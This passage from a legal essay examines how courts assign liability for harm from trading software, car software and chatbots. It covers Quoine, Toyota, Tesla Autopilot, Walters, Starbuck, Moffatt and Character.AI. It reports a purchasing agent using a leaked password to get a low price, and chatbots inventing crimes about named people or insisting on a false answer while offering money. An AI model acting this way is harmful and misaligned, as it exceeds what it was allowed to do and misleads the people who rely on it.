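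The majority also doubted that there had been any relevant mistake. Both sides' orders had followed their programming, and the customers were wrong only about how reliable the exchange was, which was not a term of the sale. The majority examined Boonen's knowledge in case this did not settle the matter. Quoine lost on breach of contract but defeated a separate claim that it held B2C2's bitcoin on trust.

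### What any reasonable trader would have thought

Lord Mance, a retired British judge who sat on the case, dissented, objecting that the majority's approach ignored the circumstances of the actual trades. Under that approach, Quoine had to prove either that Boonen had predicted this particular breakdown or that he believed every possible sale at his price would be a mistake. Lord Mance would have considered instead what any reasonable trader would have thought, knowing what was happening that night. He had no doubt that such a trader would have recognized a mistake. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen had e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

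Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that traders who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He would have let Quoine undo the sales, because nobody had shown that this would hurt B2C2 or anyone else. He added that the same malfunction could happen without carelessness, for example if a mouse ate through a cable.

The majority called a similar argument from Quoine "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade through software that gave them no chance to review a deal before it became binding, and the e-mail showed only what Boonen thought after the contracts were made. The majority's concern about certainty had some basis, since B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Lord Mance noted that nobody had relied on those sales as an obstacle to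 undoing the trades, but in another case someone might.

An advantage of Lord Mance's test is that a court could apply it to an AI system that nobody fully understands, because it doesn't depend on how the software arrived at its price. The test suits a dispute in which the remedy is to return a windfall, but it would be hard to justify in a criminal trial. Lord Mance compared it with the law on dishonesty, where judges apply the standards of honest people to what a defendant did. But in those cases they first establish what the defendant actually knew, whereas in *Quoine* the knowledge he relied on was hypothetical too. If a jury convicted a trader of spoofing because a reasonable person watching the orders would have recognised the pattern, it would do so without proof of the trader's intent.

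### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

In *Coscia* and *Quoine*, judges traced the software's behaviour to a rule in the code, and the rule to a person who had chosen it for a reason. A learning system, such as the neural network of Bathaee's imagined trader, has no such rule to trace. The majority in *Quoine* started by asking why someone had programmed the software to produce a particular output. If B2C2 had instead trained a model to set its prices, and the model had learned to charge 250 times the market rate whenever few orders were left, nobody would have programmed it to charge that price.

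The Singapore Court of Appeal described B2C2's software in *Quoine* as deterministic and as unable to develop its own responses to changing conditions. The second description is closer to what the court's reasoning requires. A trained model can also be deterministic, if its developer stops it learning and removes chance from its answers, but the developer still didn't write the rules it follows. A simple program that simulates dice rolls isn't deterministic, yet its programmer can know every result it might produce. If a lawyer relied only on determinism, *Quoine* would cover such a trained model, and the court would search the programmer's mind for a decision the programmer never made. The trial judge partly anticipated this problem and expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

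Later rulings have dealt with related questions. In *United States v. Smith* (2025), the subject of Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, the defendants were three former JPMorgan traders, so the judges did not have to find intent behind behaviour that software had learned. In August 2026 another federal appeals court ruled in a dispute over a shopping agent that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the CFAA, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). A court may still have to decide which person that was and what they intended.

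The *Quoine* majority also considered what people learned while the program was running, and that part of its approach does carry over to learning systems. Suppose a trader's model learned to behave like Coscia's software. Fill rates of 35% for small orders and 0.08% for large ones would not prove that the trader planned this. But if the trader read those figures and left the model running, a jury could reasonably infer that they intended the next day's orders to work the same way. Such knowledge can support liability for later trades, but it rarely helps with the first ones because they happen too quickly. One of Coscia's rounds took less than a second, and Boonen learned of his 13 trades only the next morning.

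## How have courts handled software failures that nobody could trace or predict?

People injured by faulty software usually sue for negligence or a product defect, so they don't have to prove intent. But they must link the injury to something wrong with the product, which can be just as hard if the software kept no record of what it did. Much of the American law on this comes from car crash cases.

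### A Camry outside a school

In April 2009 Ida St. John, 83, stopped her 2005 Toyota Camry at a stop sign outside an elementary school in Georgia. She later testified that when she lifted her foot from the brake, the car took off without her touching the accelerator, and that braking did nothing. The car crossed the school yard and hit a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. She died in 2012, and her grandson continued the lawsuit. It was one of many such suits brought after Toyota's 2009 and 2010 recalls, and was due to be the first injury or death claim to reach trial in the consolidated federal litigation (Insurance Journal, 2013).

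In this Camry, software decided how far to open the throttle, which controls the engine's power. One large part of the program, known in the case as Task X, calculated the throttle angle, watched for faults and started the fail-safe modes. After reviewing the source code, the claimant's experts said it was so complex, and broke so many coding standards, that it contained bugs which could corrupt the computer's memory. One expert compared memory corruption to a shotgun blast because it damages many places at once with unpredictable results. The corruption could stop a task from running, and the throttle might then no longer follow the pedal.

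None of the experts could say what had happened in St. John's car. They had found one bug that might open the throttle from idle, but nobody had tested it, and OC Weekly reported that the evidence arrived four months after the deadline. The judge excluded that evidence.

Judge James Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, nevertheless ruled that the case could go to a jury. The experts could explain how such failures happen, but they could not testify that one had caused this crash, because they had shown only that it was possible. Jurors could decide the cause themselves. If they believed that St. John had pressed the brake and not the accelerator, they could conclude that the car had malfunctioned, and they could infer a design defect from the evidence about the code.

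Toyota objected that the claimant couldn't identify the defect. Selna answered that Georgia's courts already let jurors infer a defect when the failure destroys the evidence, as when a blowout destroys the faulty section of a tyre. The Camry's software didn't log its own failures, so he predicted that Georgia's highest court would not make a claimant "trace the untraceable". He added that a log in which nobody found a failure would have helped Toyota. On this reasoning, a manufacturer that keeps no records gives up a possible defence, whereas under a test of awareness it might benefit from knowing less.

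### The malfunction doctrine

Under the malfunction doctrine, set out in section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, jurors may infer that a defect caused an accident without proof of a specific defect. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and causes other than a defect present at the time of sale must not be solely responsible for it. If a new car's brakes fail on the drive home from the showroom, the buyer needn't show which valve was faulty. The European Union's revised product liability rules contain a similar presumption.

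Many claims about older products fail on the second condition. Toyota cited Georgia cases in which claimants had lost because they couldn't exclude other explanations. In one, a truck's brakes might have failed because of a poor repair or a heavy trailer. Selna distinguished these cases because the parties agreed that a part had failed and disputed only why. In St. John's case, they disputed whether anything had failed. The only rival explanation was that she had pressed the wrong pedal, and jurors could decide that by judging her testimony.

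That reasoning works only if there is no plausible third explanation, such as wear in a four-year-old car. It also depends heavily on the driver's account, and a driver who presses the wrong pedal may sincerely believe it was the brake. The ruling has limited authority because a federal judge was predicting what a state court would do, and he decided only that a jury could hear the claim.

The judge dismissed the separate negligence claim because Georgia doesn't recognise one for careless design. Carelessness still mattered, because Georgia's courts decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer, a test much like the one for negligence. St. John's experts proposed a system that would cut the power if the brake pedal and throttle were both active. A claim for failure to warn also survived, because Toyota had received repeated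 complaints about cars surging.

The doctrine will be harder to apply to many AI systems because it requires a shared idea of what the product should have done. Everyone agrees that a car shouldn't speed up while its driver is braking. The purchasing agent that used a leaked password, however, got the low price its user wanted. Jurors might easily trace the cause from a log of its every step, but they would have no obvious malfunction from which to infer a defect. They would first have to decide which methods a purchasing agent should avoid.

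### Skid marks in Oklahoma

A jury reached a verdict on Toyota's software in *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma in September 2007 when it sped up and hit a wall. The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota had won three earlier jury trials over sudden acceleration, but the plaintiffs in those cases hadn't relied on the theory about the software used in *Bookout*.

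Bookout's lawyers called two software experts, Philip Koopman and Michael Barr, who had also prepared evidence for St. John's case. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), in an account sympathetic to the claimants, describes their testimony about single bits of memory changing value and about software tasks stopping and disabling the fail-safes. The claimants also presented skid marks as evidence. Their lawyer said that the marks proved Bookout had been braking and that Toyota couldn't explain them away, so the jurors didn't have to rely on her word alone.

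NASA engineers had earlier examined Toyota's software and found no specific defect that caused unintended acceleration. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr maintains that his team did find one. But a bug that can open a throttle may not have opened the one in Bookout's car. The skid marks made a malfunction more likely but didn't show which bug was responsible.

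In October 2013 the jurors awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and the same to Schwarz's family. They also found that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013). That finding allowed them to add punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, but they never set an amount. Toyota settled with Bookout before sunrise the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota faces the wrath of a jury* (2013). Beasley Allen, a law firm that sued Toyota over sudden acceleration, says the settlement amount is confidential. Because of the settlement, no appeal court reviewed the experts' evidence or the finding of recklessness.

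The jury's finding of recklessness is striking because recklessness is a mental state, and the jurors didn't need to know exactly what the software had done to find it. They could judge Toyota on how it wrote and checked its code, which they had heard a great deal about.

### The driver who dropped his phone

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in his Model S near Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was limited to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light, then hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered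 severe injuries.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the Tesla detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alert or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash without indicating why. Mary Cummings, one of the claimants' experts, couldn't tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or they had failed independently. The claimants called the relationship between the systems "opaque". Tesla replied that its brakes weren't designed to detect a stationary car from the side, and that no evidence showed any other car would have stopped.

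The claimants didn't have to settle this, because they also criticised choices Tesla had made long before the crash. In its manual, Tesla said drivers should use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the company let them switch it on elsewhere. General Motors already confined its system to suitable roads. Tesla's car checked for attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, so a driver could pass the check while looking at the floor. In three months the system had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, and he would often pull over, put the car into park and start again. Federal investigators had recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for, and Tesla didn't respond.

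These choices made it possible to argue about foreseeability without explaining what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash. Tesla might not have predicted how its system would react to the Tahoe, but it had plenty of warning that drivers would stop paying attention.

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. Judge Beth Bloom answered that an injury can have several legal causes, and that there was evidence Autopilot had made drivers complacent. This was the weaker part of the claimants' case, since their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Bloom let the claims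 for defective design and failure to warn go to trial, and dismissed those for defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

Bloom also allowed the claimants to seek punitive damages. In Florida, this required clear and convincing evidence that Tesla had shown "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". A state appeals court had rejected a similar request in another Autopilot case four months earlier, calling the features "state-of-the-art". Bloom said the evidence before her was stronger, because it included the investigators' warning and showed that Tesla could restrict where Autopilot worked. The company could be reckless about the danger from drivers like McGee even though nobody there could have known about his phone.

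### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jurors put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). They valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.6 million. Of that share, $19.5 million was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jurors added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

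Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the judgment reversed or, failing that, the punitive damages reduced to three times the compensation. If the court tripled only Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $128 million.

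Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jurors held the driver primarily responsible. But a percentage of fault divides responsibility for the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, so a company can be a third responsible and still have been reckless. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. This objection is more serious because one competitor's safeguard doesn't automatically set the standard for everyone, though here federal investigators had also recommended the safeguard. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

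The case also shows that a failure can be hard to trace when the manufacturer holds the data. In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the claimants did not exist. Crash data sometimes helps the manufacturer. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

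### Criminal charges against drivers

Prosecutors have focused on the person in the driver's seat. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down instead of at the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

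Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in December 2019 when his Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

Neither prosecution required proof that the driver meant to hurt anyone. A driver's lapse is also easier to prove than a company's. A camera inside the Uber car filmed Vasquez looking away, whereas many engineers and managers made the decisions behind the software, and perhaps none of them knew enough to be guilty alone. Jurors in the Benavides case did find a company reckless to a degree that Florida's courts compare to manslaughter, but that was a civil case with a lower standard of proof.

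Two prosecutions are too few to establish a rule, and companies don't always escape penalties. In 2014 American prosecutors charged Toyota with wire fraud, and the company paid $1.2 billion under an agreement to defer prosecution. The charge concerned misleading statements about floor mats and sticking pedals, not faulty software. Prosecutors could therefore look for intent in what people at Toyota had said, without explaining why any particular car had crashed. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would protect the person in the driver's seat from many driving charges when an authorised car is driving itself.

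### Claims that never reach a verdict

The civil verdicts show that courts can compensate victims without identifying the exact cause of a failure, but they don't show how often victims succeed. Reported cases are a biased sample because many claims settle. According to Fortune (2025), suits against Tesla over crashes often end in dismissal or settlement, and jury trials are rare. The Benavides case could also have settled, but Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement (Electrek, 2026). Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In 2013 Selna approved a $1.8 billion settlement between Toyota and consumers, many of whom had complained that the alleged defects reduced the value of their cars.

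This selection can distort the record in either direction. A company that expects to lose has good reason to settle, and a confidential settlement can keep both the amount and the evidence about its software from the public. It may prefer to go to trial when the driver is an unsympathetic claimant. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, were standing beside a parked car.

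Other claims are never pursued because they cost too much to prove. Barr's report on Toyota's software ran to 800 pages. That kind of work can be worth paying for after a death, or when hundreds of claimants can use the same evidence, but a timber supplier who lost a few thousand dollars to a purchasing agent would probably never sue.

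## What have courts decided about harmful statements by chatbots?

Claimants can usually show that a chatbot made a harmful statement because the words appeared on somebody's screen. Unlike the claimants against Toyota, they don't need an 800-page report on the code to show what the software produced. Their difficulty is that nobody at the company wrote the words, approved them or knew about them. Judges have mostly dealt with this by looking at what people at the company did, such as testing the system, ignoring a complaint or putting the chatbot on the company's website.

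### An invented embezzler

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he gave it a link to the complaint instead, ChatGPT first said it couldn't open links, but after several more attempts it produced a summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. The real suit did not involve embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, knew within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, for defamation.

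In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes in detail. The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. He had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. This ground depends heavily on the reader, since someone who had never heard of the foundation might have believed the output.

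The second ground was fault. Georgia law compares a publisher with a reasonable publisher of ordinary skill in the same profession, and Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters didn't call anyone to contradict him. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would invent things. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors".

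That answer fits Learned Hand's formula, under which a company that knows of a risk is negligent only if it failed to take a worthwhile precaution. But delaying a release is also a precaution. A claimant who could name a cheap fix that OpenAI had skipped, or a test it had failed, would have a better argument than Walters did.

As a public figure, Walters also had to meet the constitutional requirement of "actual malice" by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false, and knowing that ChatGPT sometimes invents accusations was not enough.

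The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that he had suffered no loss and wasn't seeking compensation. He couldn't get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law requires first.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman considers the defamation claim against OpenAI too weak to teach lawyers much. He notes that if OpenAI's general warnings were enough to defeat such a claim, nobody could win a defamation case over statements a chatbot made up. He also doubts that industry practice is a neutral measure, because OpenAI is big enough to set the standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not.

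### Complaining first

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, told Google about its chatbot's false statements long before he sued. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist, so he posted about it on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February she wrote that she had tried to help but failed, and that she had resigned. In July and August 2025 he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department. He alleges that over the next two months Google's AI tools produced 22 more false statements about him, including reports of sexual assaults, a criminal record and abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not claim that any of these statements is true.

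In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused in July to dismiss the claim. Starbuck is also a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice, and prove it of the particular people at Google responsible for the statements rather than the company in general. Adams thought it possible that letters sent to Google had identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who police the outputs, and that those people had done nothing. Google objected that the letters went to lawyers, not engineers. The judge replied that running such a tool is a team effort, and that without evidence no one could rule out that the lawyers were part of the team.

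Starbuck also relied on statements Google's AI had made to him about itself. One answer described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Another gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received false statements about him. Google pointed out that he was asking the judge to believe a system that, by his own account, constantly made things up. Adams let both allegations stand because a claimant in Delaware has to show only that success is possible at this stage. At trial, these statements should be given very little weight unless Google's own records support them, since a chatbot can also make up claims about itself.

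The letters are much better evidence because they could have given particular people the awareness that Walters couldn't prove. But they don't show that anyone knew about later statements. If Starbuck complained in July about an invented assault, and the system invented a shooting in October, nobody at Google would have seen the October statement. Still, people who know that a system keeps inventing crimes for one named man have good reason to expect another. Their position is similar to that of the trader who reads his model's suspicious fill rates and leaves it running.

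Google argued that its warnings about accuracy ruled out malice, as OpenAI's warnings had helped to do in *Walters*. Adams declined to consider Google's warnings yet, because nobody had shown what they said or who saw them. Adams also did not decide whether a chatbot's output can ever be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can.

Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar statements by its chatbot. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias, and that no American court had by then awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

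Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have a stronger claim than either man. It sued Google in March 2025. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the contractor's sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. Some customers said they had read in Google's search results that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. If these allegations are right, Wolf River can point to readers who believed the statement and to money it lost as a result. If the court treats it as a private figure, it may have to prove only that Google was careless. It would still need evidence of what a careful company would have done to prevent the error, which Walters lacked.

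### The company's own statement

German courts can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding anyone at fault. In LG Hamburg (2025), the regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) in Hamburg applied this rule to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. In August 2025, Grok's account replied to a German user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on public money. The list included the campaigning group Campact and said that Campact got a high share of its income from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any, and xAI offered no evidence that it did.

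The judges dealt only briefly with the fact that a machine had written the post. They reasoned that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on its account. They also thought readers would give the statements extra weight, rather than discount them as automated, because Grok described its answers as based on facts.

A longer judgment followed in May 2026, after a Munich publishing house and one of its companies complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. When somebody typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. The publisher said the system had confused it with unrelated companies.

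In LG München I (2026), the judges mostly granted the order the publisher sought. Google relied on earlier rulings that protect search engines, under which an operator has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The judges held that those rulings cover links to other people's writing, but the summary used its own words and structure, and it connected the publisher with companies that none of the linked pages connected it with. They treated the statement as Google's because Google had introduced the system and alone had influence over its algorithms.

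The strongest part of this reasoning is that some victims might otherwise have no one to sue. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never made the accusation, and if Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim whose case needed some investigation might not be able to sue Google either. The judges also thought that Google could have checked the summary against its sources. They were willing to consider that a duty to check might begin only after a complaint, but the publisher had complained twice. Google first replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and eight days later a search still produced a similar summary.

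Under German law, the meaning of a statement depends on how a reasonable audience would understand it, not on what the speaker intended, so the lack of a human author made little difference. Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges answered that users' ability to check a false statement does not excuse it, and that nothing in the summary itself suggested it was unreliable. In *Walters*, by contrast, the warnings had helped OpenAI on both meaning and fault.

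Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Within days, another German court took a different view. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, describes a Berlin ruling of 1 June that rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries. The judges reasoned that users understand such text as a digest of other people's websites, for which the search company only supplies the technology. Grünecker prefers this approach because it is closer to how European law has long treated intermediaries. The reasoning is persuasive for an accurate digest, but it doesn't help someone harmed by a claim that appears on none of the websites.

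These German orders only require a company to stop. To get damages, a claimant would generally have to prove intent or negligence, and a court can fine a company for disobeying an order only if the company was at fault. If Google took serious steps to block the accusation and its system still produced a new version, its lawyers could again argue that the output was unpredictable.

### Wrong answers about a fare and a campus

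A chatbot's mistake can also harm the person using it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, so he took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

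In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss, but no intent to mislead. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

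Rivers didn't have to consider whether anyone could have predicted the answer, because Air Canada gave him no evidence about how its chatbot worked. A small-claims decision like this doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning suits a business that uses a chatbot to explain its own rules. Air Canada knew its refund policy and could have tested the chatbot on the questions customers were likely to ask, while OpenAI can't test its chatbot on every lawsuit a journalist might mention.

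The Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim about a general-purpose chatbot. In June 2025, a man named Liang used the chatbot to look up universities for a sibling, and it gave him the wrong location for a main campus, according to *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026). When he challenged the answer, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, according to Gowling WLG, an international law firm. Gowling WLG dates the dismissal to January 2026, but Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) records that the court published the case on 29 December 2025. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

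CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* identifies three issues. The first was whether the chatbot's offer of money was a declaration of intent by the company, which would make it binding. The judges held that it was not. Nobody at the company had decided to make the offer or authorised the chatbot to make it. Few users would have thought otherwise, so this part of the ruling is easy to accept. The question would be harder if a shop's chatbot offered a customer a 10% refund, because a shop might well make such an offer.

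The second issue was whether strict product liability applied. The judges applied a fault standard instead, reasoning that generating text is a service, not a product. A user therefore has to prove that the provider was careless and that the error caused a loss. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the judges were also concerned that strict liability could hold back innovation. The third issue was whether the company had met its duty of care. They found no fault, and Liang had not proved a loss in any case. Gowling WLG describes Chinese courts as strict about illegal content and transparency but "pragmatic on accuracy". A provider doesn't have to guarantee that each answer is right, but it does have to take precautions, even though outputs are unpredictable.

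### Suicide and violence

The most serious claims involve deaths, and lawyers in these cases have mostly avoided arguing about who intended the chatbot's words. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Her claims included negligence, strict product liability for a defective design and a failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, and intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct that was deliberate or reckless.

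In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the other claims proceed. The defendants had argued that Character.AI was a service, and that product liability doesn't cover ideas and words. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the failure to check users' ages or give them a way to report problems, but not where they concerned the ideas in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

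This conflicts less with the Hangzhou ruling than the labels suggest. Liang complained that an answer was false, and Conway would probably not have applied product liability to that either. Garcia's approach also largely avoids the problem of unpredictability. Her lawyers had to show that the company had let children talk to the characters without adequate protection and that better protection would have prevented her son's death, but not that anyone could have foreseen a particular sentence. No jury considered these questions, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products.

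*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, takes a similar approach. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself that April after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other claims. In October they amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct, alleging that it had weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm in the year before his death. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

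The intent alleged in *Raine* concerns people's decision to change the rules, not the words ChatGPT produced months later. Raine's parents can win on defective design or negligence without proving that intent. It matters mainly for punitive damages, which in California require malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. Internal messages about such a decision would be ordinary evidence of a mental state, like the specification that recorded what Sarao wanted from his trading software.

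Other claimants also allege that a developer knew of the risk. Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly putting millions of consumers at risk" for a competitive advantage. Scott Winters, the plaintiff, says he lost his career, his ministry and his home because of his conversations with ChatGPT. But ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes claims of product liability and negligence per se, which treats the breach of a safety statute as carelessness. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI knew of the risk.

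Some claims rest on a warning the company received about one user rather than on the chatbot's general behaviour. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes from a complaint by a woman whose harasser used ChatGPT to write clinical-sounding reports about her and sent them to her family and colleagues. She says that she gave OpenAI his name, described the reports and asked it to intervene, and that it chose not to. Her claims include negligence and defective design. If she is right, OpenAI could have decided whether to keep serving him based on conduct it already knew about, without predicting what its model would write.

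The family of a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University makes a related claim, negligent entrustment, among its eight counts against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. This claim usually applies to someone who lends a car or a gun to a person they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. It is hard to apply to OpenAI unless the company had some warning about this user, because a company with hundreds of millions of users doesn't choose each one the way a car's owner chooses a borrower.

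A court has also consolidated several of the suits against OpenAI. Consolidation only determines how a court manages the cases, so the National Law Review goes too far when it concludes that "We couldn't have known" is no longer a winning argument. But consolidation does let the claimants share the cost of searching OpenAI's internal safety tests for evidence of what its staff knew.

### Attorneys general and prosecutors

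State attorneys general have also sued. Kentucky's sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Florida's sued OpenAI in June. Such suits commonly allege that the company presented its chatbot as safe for children when it was not. This claim concerns statements that people at the company chose to make, so it avoids the question of who intended the chatbot's statements.

Under many state consumer-protection laws, a company can be liable for a misleading claim without intending to deceive. Florida's statute reserves civil penalties for "willful" violations, but it counts a violation as willful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive, so the term covers ordinary carelessness.

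Chatbot statements have become part of criminal investigations in at least two places. In November 2025, Paris prosecutors expanded an existing investigation of X to include posts by Grok that denied the purpose of the gas chambers at Auschwitz. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of the university shooting.

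Opening an investigation is much easier than proving a crime. To convict someone in Florida of helping another person commit a crime, prosecutors generally have to show that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen. As in Jitesh Thakkar's case, the outcome would depend on what people knew about one customer, so prosecutors would probably need to show that someone at OpenAI had read the conversations before the shooting.

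The main decisions so far compare as follows.

| Case | Standard | Outcome | Treatment of unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
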